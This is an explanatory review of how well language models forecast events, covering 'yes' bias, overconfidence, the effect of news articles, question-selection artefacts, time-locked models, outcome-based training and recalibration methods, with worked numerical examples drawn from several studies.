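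In Metaculus's *FutureEval* tournaments, good supporting software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, and most winning bots recalibrate their forecasts. Metaculus also tells its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on things staying as they are, so these bots' forecasts don't show what the model would have answered without that instruction.

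Testing models without search better shows what they learned from training text. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the questions that resolved after June 2025, about half of the total, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234.

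So the Claude models' knowledge from training helped them only a little. The newer versions were no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. About 480 of the later questions had resolved before Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff, so the test did not purely measure forecasting for that model.

The two studies used different questions, so the difference between their Brier scores, 0.19 without search and 0.11 with it, does not measure the effect of search. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does not rank systems across papers, partly because many papers leave out details of how the systems worked.

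### Too high on "yes"

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested for directional bias in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and its background but could not search. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") from each forecast and averaged the differences. On average, Claude overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7.1 percentage points, GPT-4o by 11.8 and Gemini by 14.0.

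This was not a live test, and the models had probably seen some of the answers. Spiro flagged 154 questions (27%) on which all three models were more than 95% sure and right. Those questions added almost nothing to the average error, so the bias on the other 414 must have been larger, at roughly 10 points for Claude, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for Gemini. But this rule also flags easy questions, so the remaining set is harder than a fresh set would be.

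A model's average forecast can be too high even if the model has no bias towards "yes". Suppose each of its forecasts is halfway between the correct probability and 50%. If 15% of the events happen, its forecasts will average 32.5%, which looks like a large "yes" bias. On a set of questions where 85% of the events happen, the same model will average 67.5%, which looks like a "no" bias.

In Spiro's results, when the models gave a probability of about 50%, fewer than half of the events usually happened. This counts against simple hedging of this kind, because a model that only moved accurate forecasts towards the middle would still be right at 50%. However, a model that gave 50% whenever it had little information would produce the same pattern on any set of questions where "no" is the more common answer.

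Li, Li and Cong don't report their models' average error, but their results limit how large it could be for Claude Opus. They grouped its forecasts and compared each group's average with the share of events that happened. On the later questions, the average squared gap was 0.012. The average gap can't be larger than the square root of that number, so Opus's forecasts were at most about 11 percentage points too high or too low on average. An average error as large as Gemini's in Spiro's test would have produced an average squared gap of at least 0.02.

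### Too sure or too cautious

Studies disagree about whether language models are overconfident. KalshiBench, a 2025 study by Lukas Nel cited by Li, Li and Cong, used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. It found leading models consistently overconfident, and most of them did worse than a forecaster who always gave the base rate. Alur and colleagues concluded that their system's forecasts were too close to 50%, so that an event with a true chance of 85% might get 60%. They suspect that training on human ratings causes this, although the same kind of training made models more confident on multiple-choice questions.

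Averaging explains part of the caution. Suppose that nine of ten runs find nothing useful and give a forecast of 55%, while the tenth finds a decisive announcement and gives 95%. The average is 59%, which is much too low given the announcement, even though each forecast was reasonable given what that run found. Averaging also makes the forecasts of groups of people too cautious. When Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' median forecasts, the best multiplier was 1.72, almost exactly the value they used for their own system. The best multiplier for the system was 2.27, so its forecasts were somewhat more cautious than the superforecasters'.

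The result was very different in the live test without search, where the system scored 0.361. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored better, so the system must have been confidently wrong about many of the 64 markets. It was overconfident when it lacked recent news and too cautious on other questions when it had some, which resembles the hard-easy effect.

If models had learned from retrospective text to treat weak clues as strong ones, more information should make their forecasts too extreme. Systems with search make cautious forecasts, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but it isn't conclusive because averaging could hide overconfidence in individual runs. A researcher could check by grouping individual runs by the number of articles the model had read and plotting a calibration curve for each group.

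### What news does to a forecast

News should help a forecaster, but journalists choose what to report. They write about a rumoured merger, but not about two companies that continue as before. A model that takes each article as a sign that the event is coming will forecast too many events.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions about events after their cutoffs, with 25 questions on each of six topics. The models answered first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts from before each question's creation date. With the news, accuracy averaged over the four models rose from 47% to 59% on finance and from 52% to 59% on sports, but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. Over all six topics, it went from 64% to 62%. With so few questions per topic, some of these changes could be due to chance.

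Accuracy is the safest measure here because the "confidence" numbers requested from the models seem to have two different meanings. Some "no" answers came with a confidence of 0.85, apparently an 85% chance of "no", while others came with 0.34, apparently a 34% chance of "yes". This makes the study's Brier scores hard to interpret.

The mistakes show how news coverage can mislead a model. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model correctly answered "no", but it switched to "yes" after reading headlines from April and May that called an increase likely. Another model correctly answered "no" when asked whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,050, then changed its answer after reading excerpts about record highs. In both cases, recent articles about a possible change outweighed the model's more accurate estimate of how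 often such changes happen.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured the direction of the effect. They used 500 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, all with answers that news could plausibly affect. Only 15% resolved "yes". Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, answered the questions with and without real news articles collected before the forecast date. In another run, Qwen read only the most relevant articles, with a prompt that stressed base rates and warned against speculative coverage. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the approximate score each forecaster would get if its average error were subtracted from all its forecasts.

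| Forecaster | Average forecast | Points above the true 15% | Brier score | Brier score without the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 18 | 0.159 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, news | 49% | 34 | 0.250 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, fewer articles and base-rate prompt | 39% | 24 | 0.184 | 0.126 |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 27 | 0.192 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, news | 48% | 33 | 0.226 | 0.117 |

News made both models' scores worse, and nearly all of the decline came from forecasts shifting in one direction. With the average error removed, the scores with and without news are close. News even made the models slightly better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Unequal coverage of restaurants had the same effect in theory, raising every probability without changing the ranking.

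The average forecast also rose with the number of articles, from 20% when the search found nothing relevant to 46% when it found three to five. Some of that rise may be justified, because events that are about to happen attract more coverage. But when Lu and Zhang had Qwen forecast from each article separately and took the median, the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. The articles were the same, so reading them together must have made the forecasts worse.

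This experiment separates the effect of coverage a model reads while answering from the effect of coverage in its training text. The 16-point rise for Qwen came from the articles it read while answering, since its training was the same in both runs. Its forecasts were already 18 points too high before that rise, and this error must have another source, such as its training text, its post-training or a tendency to hedge towards 50%. The separation is imperfect because a model also learns in training how much weight to give an article.

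Market prices from the same dates had a Brier score of 0.074 on these questions, so traders who could read the same news judged it well. Alur and colleagues' much stronger system also improved with search. The upward push may therefore be mainly a weakness of small models rather than a problem with the news, although Karkar and Chopra saw similar mistakes in larger models.

### The questions are a selection too

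A model has a "yes" bias when the probability it gives to "yes" is, on average, higher than the share of questions that resolve "yes". Changing the mix of questions changes that share, which can create or hide a bias.

Many researchers write questions from news reports after the event because this is quick and easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that the news mostly covers things that happened and seldom mentions dull events that didn't. For example, one question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. By their estimate, over 90% of the questions in the collection containing this example were too specific in this way, and even simple programs could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting such shortcuts.

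If a question set contains too many events that happened, a model that leans towards "yes" will look well calibrated, and an unbiased model's forecasts will look too low. Some researchers try to restore the balance by adding altered versions of each question that resolve the other way. This corrects the imbalance, but the researchers have chosen the share of "yes" answers themselves, so the results can't show whether a model's forecasts match how often such events happen in the world.

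Questions written in advance can also give away their answers if researchers collect them too early. For example, a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could only have resolved "yes" by January 2024, so including it in a set of questions resolved by then reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers this way.

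*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) showed that such questions make even perfect forecasts look wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 new restaurants close in each of their first five years, so half close within five years. A perfect forecaster gives each restaurant a 50% chance of closing by then.

Suppose a researcher collects forecasts of whether restaurants will close within five years of opening, covering 100 that opened five years ago and 100 that opened two years ago. In the older group, 50 closed and 50 survived. In the younger group, 20 have already closed, and the researcher leaves out the other 80 because their outcomes aren't known yet. Of the 120 resolved questions, 70, or 58%, resolved as "yes". A forecaster who correctly gave every restaurant a 50% chance of closing would seem to be 8 points too low, while one who said 58% every time would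 seem perfectly calibrated.

The researcher can avoid this error by using only questions whose deadline has passed, which here means the older group. The direction of the error depends on the wording. If the researcher had asked whether each restaurant would stay open for five years, the 20 early closures would count as "no". Only 50 of the 120 answers, or 42%, would be "yes", and the perfect forecaster's probabilities would seem too high.

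Lehmann simulated 100,000 events with a forecaster who knew every true probability, and found that the forecasts looked too low until all the deadlines had passed. The effect also appeared in data from Metaculus, which by August 2024 had 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved yes-or-no events. Only 35 of those events had deadlines still to come, such as a US ban or forced sale of TikTok before 2025, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

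Spiro's criteria for choosing Metaculus questions did not exclude early resolutions. If the sample contains them, they made the models look less biased towards "yes" than they were, so early resolution can't explain the bias. The effect is probably small compared with the 7 to 14 points that Spiro measured.

### What a "yes" bias can reveal about training text

Text contains more about events that happened than about events that didn't, so a model that learned those frequencies should overestimate how likely events are. Spiro's result fits this prediction, but it could also arise because models favour whatever outcome the question names, which OptimismBench detected in most assistants, or because they hedge towards 50%.

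We can't tell these explanations apart with the usual form of question. The table below uses invented numbers for two events, one with a true chance of 20% and the other with a true chance of 80%. Each model answers whether each event will happen and, separately, whether it will fail to happen.

| Cause of the error | 20% event: will happen | 20% event: will fail to happen | 80% event: will happen | 80% event: will fail to happen |
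|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text doubles the odds of events | 33% | 67% | 89% | 11% |
| Lean towards the named outcome | 33% | 93% | 93% | 33% |
| Hedging towards 50% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

All three models give the unlikely event a 33% chance of happening. Most forecasting sites ask whether an unlikely change will happen, so they mainly produce data for the first column. A researcher could distinguish the three causes by asking both questions about likely events as well as unlikely ones.

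Spiro uses another kind of evidence to conclude that the models inherited human biases from what people wrote. The Metaculus crowd's errors before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, the crowd's and the models' forecasts were both about 25 points too high.

That conclusion needs stronger support, because the data cover only five topics and include only 16 technology questions from the earlier period. The crowd and the models also answered many of the same questions. If few of the predicted technologies happened to arrive on time, both sets of forecasts would look too high, whether or not one group had learned from the other. The same problem affects Spiro's finding that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Two forecasters who answered 50%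 to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on the outcome.

Even if a model does tend to overestimate the chance that events will happen, it may not overestimate the chance of success. The average probability it gives to "yes" combines forecasts of bankruptcy, which survivorship bias in training text should lower, with forecasts of profit, which it should raise. To test for survivorship bias, researchers would have to sort unresolved questions by whether "yes" means success or failure. They would also need to know whether the developer had trained the model on resolved forecasting questions, since that training could remove a bias that came from text or introduce a new one.

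## What happens when the skew is removed or corrected

If removing one feature of the training text improves a model's calibration, that feature was probably part of the problem. If a single adjustment applied to every forecast after training fixes most of the error, the error must have been similar across questions, which unequal coverage would tend to cause. If a large error remains, the model may be giving too much weight to particular clues, which hindsight would cause, or it may just lack information.

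### Models with an early cutoff

A time-locked model can't have learned how events after its cutoff turned out. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of such models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

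Catalogue dates alone don't keep later text out of the training data. A modern book may have the wrong date, and an old one may have a new introduction or new footnotes. In a Hacker News discussion of this risk (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), DGoettlich, one of Ranke-4B's developers, said the team drops documents whose source gives an uncertain date and uses the latest date when a document has several. During training, the developers check that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not facts from after it.

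Luo and colleagues delete library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. Levine and colleagues filter documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but the program missed some. The finished talkie model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In a test of how likely a European war seemed in 1930, those details would look like foresight.

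*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes in unusual detail a search for later text in a collection of Polish writing from 1800 to 1918. The archive's date field had flagged none of 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions. Searching for later dates also raises false alarms, because a 1908 document may mention loan repayments due until 1968. Kocur estimated that, after the clean-up, post-1918 text from one of the two sources still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the training data.

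Post-training can introduce modern influences into models trained on historical text. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to rate talkie's replies and to hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version wrote in modern-style lists after this training. Luo and colleagues instead built their example replies almost entirely from words in old passages. The base models are safer for testing what models learn from historical text.

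### Surprise at a sentence

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the New York Times feature "On This Day". They calculated surprise as the number of bits per byte needed to encode the text, given the model's predictions. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in time-locked models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, surprise stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

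These tests show that the cutoffs had an effect, but they don't measure calibration. If a sentence of 100 bytes has a surprise of one bit per byte, the model gives that exact sentence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, however likely the event it describes was. The probability is that small mostly because of the choice of words. New vocabulary also raises surprise by itself. In Kocur's largest model, words from after 1918 were about 3.1 bits per byte more surprising than period words in matched sentences.

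The lists also contain only events that happened, and editors chose them in hindsight. A calibration test needs events that could have happened but didn't, because a model that assigned a high probability to every event would look accurate on a list of events that all occurred.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it scores probabilities. It uses 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. One asks what an Indian nationalist historian would have written in 1922 about Thomas Macaulay's role in Indian education. The paper compares the probability a model assigns to the authentic answer with the probabilities it assigns to wrong or anachronistic ones. The base version of talkie had a Brier score of 0.157, and its "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web text, scored 0.163.

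The older text therefore gave talkie slightly better probabilities for what people of the period wrote, the kind of calibration the theory predicts. This result doesn't show whether those people were right about the future. The share-trading tests of time-locked models by He and colleagues did use later events, but they measured trading results instead of the accuracy of stated probabilities. None of these tests shows whether events happen 70% of the time when a time-locked model gives them a 70% chance.

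Time-locking also leaves most of the skew in place. Talkie's training text usually describes the Thirty Years War and the First World War in retrospect. Time-locking also can't recover lost documents, and nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one collection of books that a university library kept. A model locked to 1930 may have learned from thousands of company histories that persistence leads to success, and it would apply that lesson to a company founded in 1931.

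Time-locked models are therefore more useful as a test than as a remedy. A researcher could ask talkie's base model yes-or-no questions about the 1930s, drawn from complete records such as company registers or election returns. These records would supply thousands of known outcomes, few of which would have leaked into the training data. If retrospective text causes overconfidence, the model's probabilities should be too extreme even before any post-training.

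### Training on outcomes

Developers can also have a model forecast past questions without seeing the outcomes, then use those outcomes to train it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions from Polymarket and picked a random date when each was open. A model with 14 billion parameters read news headlines from before that date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. In a second experiment, the researchers added 100,000 automatically written questions.

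The model went through the questions once, in date order. The researchers avoided a second pass because the model would then, in their words, learn the future. It would be forecasting events whose outcomes had already influenced its training, as any model trained on retrospective text does when it forecasts the events that text covers.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on 5,120 questions that another program wrote from news articles. They used the logarithmic score, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the forecast probability. This penalizes false certainty much more heavily than an uncertain forecast. If the event doesn't happen, a 99% forecast scores −4.6 and a 50% forecast scores −0.7.

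In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a model answer open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and give the probability that its answer was correct. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model was poorly calibrated. When they rewarded only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Combining the two rewards gave the best results.

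The table shows calibration before and after such training. The lower four rows come from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, in which Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) retested Turtel and colleagues' 2026 model, built on Qwen3-32B, and Chandak and colleagues' model, built on Qwen3-8B.

| Starting model | Test questions | Calibration error, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
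| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089, 0.062 | 0.215, 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.218, 0.104 | 0.247, 0.179 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,614 from Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.111, 0.046 | 0.158, 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B | the same 1,614 | 0.164, 0.084 | 0.185, 0.157 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,208 from Kalshi | 0.097, 0.159 | 0.238, 0.258 |
| Qwen3-8B | the same 3,208 | 0.116, 0.093 | 0.258, 0.244 |

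The "after" figures in the first row combine seven runs, which accounts for part of the gain. Calibration improved in every row except Kalshi, where the trained version of Qwen3-32B was less well calibrated than the original. Some of what it had learned therefore applied only to questions like those in its training.

A model can also be trained continuously on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that writes about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and rewards them once the outcomes are known.

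### What outcome training reveals about the cause

These gains show that the errors can be corrected, but not where they came from, because outcome data can correct a bias equally well whether the model learned it from text or in post-training.

One of Chandak and colleagues' experiments tested the effect of the training text itself. More than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer in their wording or background. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, whereas training on 30,000 questions with these leaks removed made it better. Training on text that reveals outcomes can therefore worsen real forecasts. Here, though, the model probably got worse because it learned to look for the answer in the question, not because of hindsight.

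Training on outcomes can also create overconfidence that isn't in the text. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several forecasts for the same question, and the training program makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The standard version also divides each reward's distance from the average by the spread of the rewards, and this division changes which forecast is best.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and a model forecasts 70%. Raising the forecast by one point improves the Brier reward by about 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. Since 0.7 × 0.006 equals 0.3 × 0.014, the two effects balance on average and the forecast stays at 70%. Dividing the rewards by their spread makes both effects about the same size. Because the event happens more often than not, upward pushes then outnumber downward ones and the forecast climbs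 towards 100%.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) confirmed this with made-up question categories whose true probabilities the researchers had set. After standard GRPO, the model gave the highest available probability to every category with a true probability above 50% and the lowest to every category below it, and its calibration error was 0.24. Without the division, the error was under 0.01. In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO, compared with 8% without the division.

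This result supports the explanation that later training causes overconfidence, because made-up categories involve no survivorship or hindsight. It doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in commercial assistants comes from later training, since their developers may use other methods and rewards.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two skills that outcome training might improve: finding evidence and turning it into probabilities. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search for news and forecast the same events on several dates. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so they are not comparable with the other Brier scores here.

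The researchers then gave each model the articles the other had found. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. When a model read the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's, its score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the improvement came from assigning better probabilities rather than from finding better articles.

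The trained model was also 0.035 better when neither version read any articles. More than half of the 0.06 improvement therefore doesn't come from weighing news, and seems more likely to come from correcting a general habit. The remaining 0.025 or so could come from reading clues more accurately, which is what correcting hindsight bias would improve.

Training on outcomes can also introduce survivorship bias. Turtel and colleagues (2026) drew their questions from news articles, as Chandak and colleagues did for most of theirs, and Turtel and colleagues discarded any question that their program couldn't resolve with high confidence. A firm that quietly stopped trading would seldom be the subject of a question, and any question about it might be discarded. Hindsight bias can return too, because, as Xu and colleagues warn, rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that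 rationalizes it. For example, a 90% forecast based on a useless clue earns a high reward whenever the event occurs.

### Recalibration curves

An easier remedy is to adjust the model's forecasts without changing the model. Alur and colleagues' system used a form of Platt scaling that multiplied the logarithm of the odds by a constant. The full method also adds a constant, and a researcher chooses both constants to fit a set of forecasts with known outcomes.

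Suppose that a model's record looks like this. Of the events it gave 90%, 60% happened. Of those it gave 50%, 33% happened, and of those it gave 10%, 14% happened. The model is both overconfident and too inclined to say "yes". The curve that fits this record takes the square root of the odds and then halves the result:

- A forecast of 90% has odds of 9. The square root is 3, half of that is 1.5, and odds of 1.5 are a probability of 60%.
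- A forecast of 50% has odds of 1. The square root is still 1, and half of that is 0.5, or 33%.
- A forecast of 10% has odds of 1/9. The square root is 1/3, and half of that is 1/6, or 14%.

Taking the square root corrects the overconfidence and halving corrects the directional bias, so the fitted numbers also measure how much of each fault the model had. If unequal coverage were the only problem, dividing the odds would be enough.

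A recalibration curve only partly corrects the error when a model gives a clue the wrong weight. Suppose a model gives 100 restaurants an 80% chance of lasting, 50 because of a good location and 50 because the owner works every shift. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second last, then 70% last overall, so the curve changes every 80% forecast to 70%. The forecasts are now perfectly calibrated across all 100 restaurants, but they are 10 points too low for those with good locations and 10 points too high for those whose owners work every shift. The expected Brier score falls from 0.22 to 0.21, whereas a model that weighted both clues correctly would score 0.20.

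Dai and colleagues fitted such curves for several models. For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034. The model's score for ranking events stayed at 0.723, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every event that happened got a higher probability than every event that didn't. A curve that always rises can't improve this score because it keeps the forecasts in the same order.

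They also found that a flexible curve fitted to the original Qwen3-32B's probabilities did as well as outcome training on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, with a Brier score of 0.137 for both. For Qwen3-8B, the curve did better, scoring 0.141 against 0.157 for the trained version. On these questions, then, much of the error that either method could fix was a regular distortion of the probabilities, not a misreading of particular cases. Unequal coverage could produce such a distortion, but so could a "yes" bias from post-training.

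The curves failed on Kalshi, where they raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to more than 0.14. Kalshi's questions probably had a different base rate from the Metaculus and Polymarket questions. The Brier scores suggest that most of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions resolved "no" and that Kalshi's were more evenly split, so a curve that had learned to lower forecasts would lower Kalshi's too much. A correction for restaurants could fail in the same way if someone applied it to bakeries.

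Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, is designed to avoid this by taking the question into account. A small, one-billion-parameter model takes the question and the larger model's forecast as input and produces a spread of possible probabilities. The spread is built from beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0 to 1. Its average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows the calibrator's uncertainty. For example, two spreads can both average 60% when one runs from about 50% to 70% and the other covers nearly the whole range.

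The researchers trained it on 7,824 resolved questions and the distribution of human forecasts for each one. For Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling. It also raised the ranking score from 0.723 to 0.742. On Kalshi questions, it lowered Qwen3-32B's calibration error to 0.059.

The calibrator reads the question, so it could in principle learn that a model overrates one kind of clue and not another. The small gain in ranking suggests that it learned little of this. The average human forecast had a ranking score of 0.958, so most of the gap between the models and people remains after the correction. Misread clues may explain part of that gap, but human forecasters could also follow the news. A calibrator trained on human forecasts could also learn the crowd's errors, such as the overestimates that Spiro found on technology questions.

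### Warnings and base rates

Users can't usually train a model or fit a curve, but they can change the prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 ForecastBench questions. Asking the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by 0.011, but this was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of prompts. Warning the model against overconfidence had no effect. Telling it to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal way of updating probabilities on evidence, worsened the score by 0.030.

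The warning may have had little to correct, because forecasts with the plain prompt were already cautious, on average only 13 points away from 50%. The base-rate prompt told models to recall a frequency instead of supplying one, so if training text has distorted that frequency, the forecast will start from a wrong base rate.

Supplying the true survival rate is more promising. On OptimismBench, models repeated a stated rate correctly when no other information was relevant. A user who supplies the rate may therefore remove most of a model's general lean towards predicting success, but not errors caused by misreading a clue.

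### Withholding the outcome

Removing unwanted information from the prompt is better than asking the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, by comparing each model's answers with those it gave when the description left out race and gender.

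Including the information typically changed Qwen2.5-7B's odds of answering "yes" by a factor of about 4, up or down. The factor rose to about 12 when the researchers told the model to ignore the information, and to about 235 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing it. These instructions reduced some systematic preferences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model gave without the information. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern.

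Christian and Mazor then let each model send a question to a fresh copy of itself. If the model removes race and gender from the question, neither can affect the copy's answer. The models didn't always use this option, and when they did, they didn't always remove every clue. Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of its questions to the copy, so a person or a separate program should do the editing.

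The experiment did not cover hindsight, but its method applies to it too. A user can start a new conversation and describe a closed restaurant as it was on opening day, instead of asking a model to judge the restaurant's prospects as if it didn't know the result. The description has to come from records made at the time, because in Zhu and colleagues' medical cases, deleting disease names did not undo the effect of a history written after the diagnosis.

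A fresh copy of the model has the same training, so it still knows famous outcomes. *SocietyBench* (2026) deals with this by replacing every name and shifting every date in an account of real events, then asking the model what happens next. This can keep the model from recalling the outcome of a particular event, but the model retains what it learned from thousands of other accounts about which clues matter.

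### Adding the failures back

The most direct remedy for survivorship is to add the missing failures to the training text. Several sources list cases before their outcomes are clear, or routinely record failures. Researchers enter clinical trials in public registries before the trials begin, so a trial with null results is on record even if no journal publishes it. Governments keep lists of insolvent companies, and some journals accept studies before the results are known.

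How much a correction reduces the skew depends on how much text it adds. Suppose that half of 1,000 restaurants last, and that each survivor gets five passages and each closure gets one, so that 2,500 of the 3,000 passages are about survivors. Adding one line from a register for every restaurant lowers the survivors' share only from 83% to 75%. Reaching the true 50% would take 2,000 extra passages about closures. A developer who doesn't know the true rate and adds failures until the balance looks right could easily add too many.

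The form of the records matters too, because a model that reproduced an insolvency list perfectly might still answer a hopeful restaurant owner with the optimism of the success stories. Rewriting the records as ordinary prose might help the model apply them to such questions.

An experiment could settle how much of the models' error comes from missing failures. talkie and its modern twin provide a pattern for it, since they share a design and an amount of computation and differ in their text. The developers' model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons of this kind. Researchers could train three base models on the same collection of text and add something different to each:

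- records of every restaurant in a region, including those that closed
- the same number of records, but only of restaurants that lasted
- an equal amount of unrelated text.

They would then ask each model about restaurants that opened after its cutoff in a different region, and check the answers by waiting for the results or using records the model had never seen. As in OptimismBench, each question should come in two versions, one about surviving and one about closing. If missing failures cause the bias, the model with complete records should give lower and more accurate survival rates than the other two. If all three are equally wrong, either missing failures are not the main cause or the model with complete records failed to apply them to ordinary questions. Also asking questions in the register's own wording would distinguish those two cases.

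The researchers could use the same models to test for hindsight bias if the records included facts from opening day, such as the rent and the owner's hours, for both businesses that survived and those that closed. Training on these records would expose a model that had learned from success stories to overrate hard work to evidence that hard work makes no difference. Its forecasts for hard-working and other owners should move closer together, even if the average forecast stayed the same. The researchers could also put all three models through identical post-training. If the differences between them disappeared, correcting the text would do little for users of the finished assistant.
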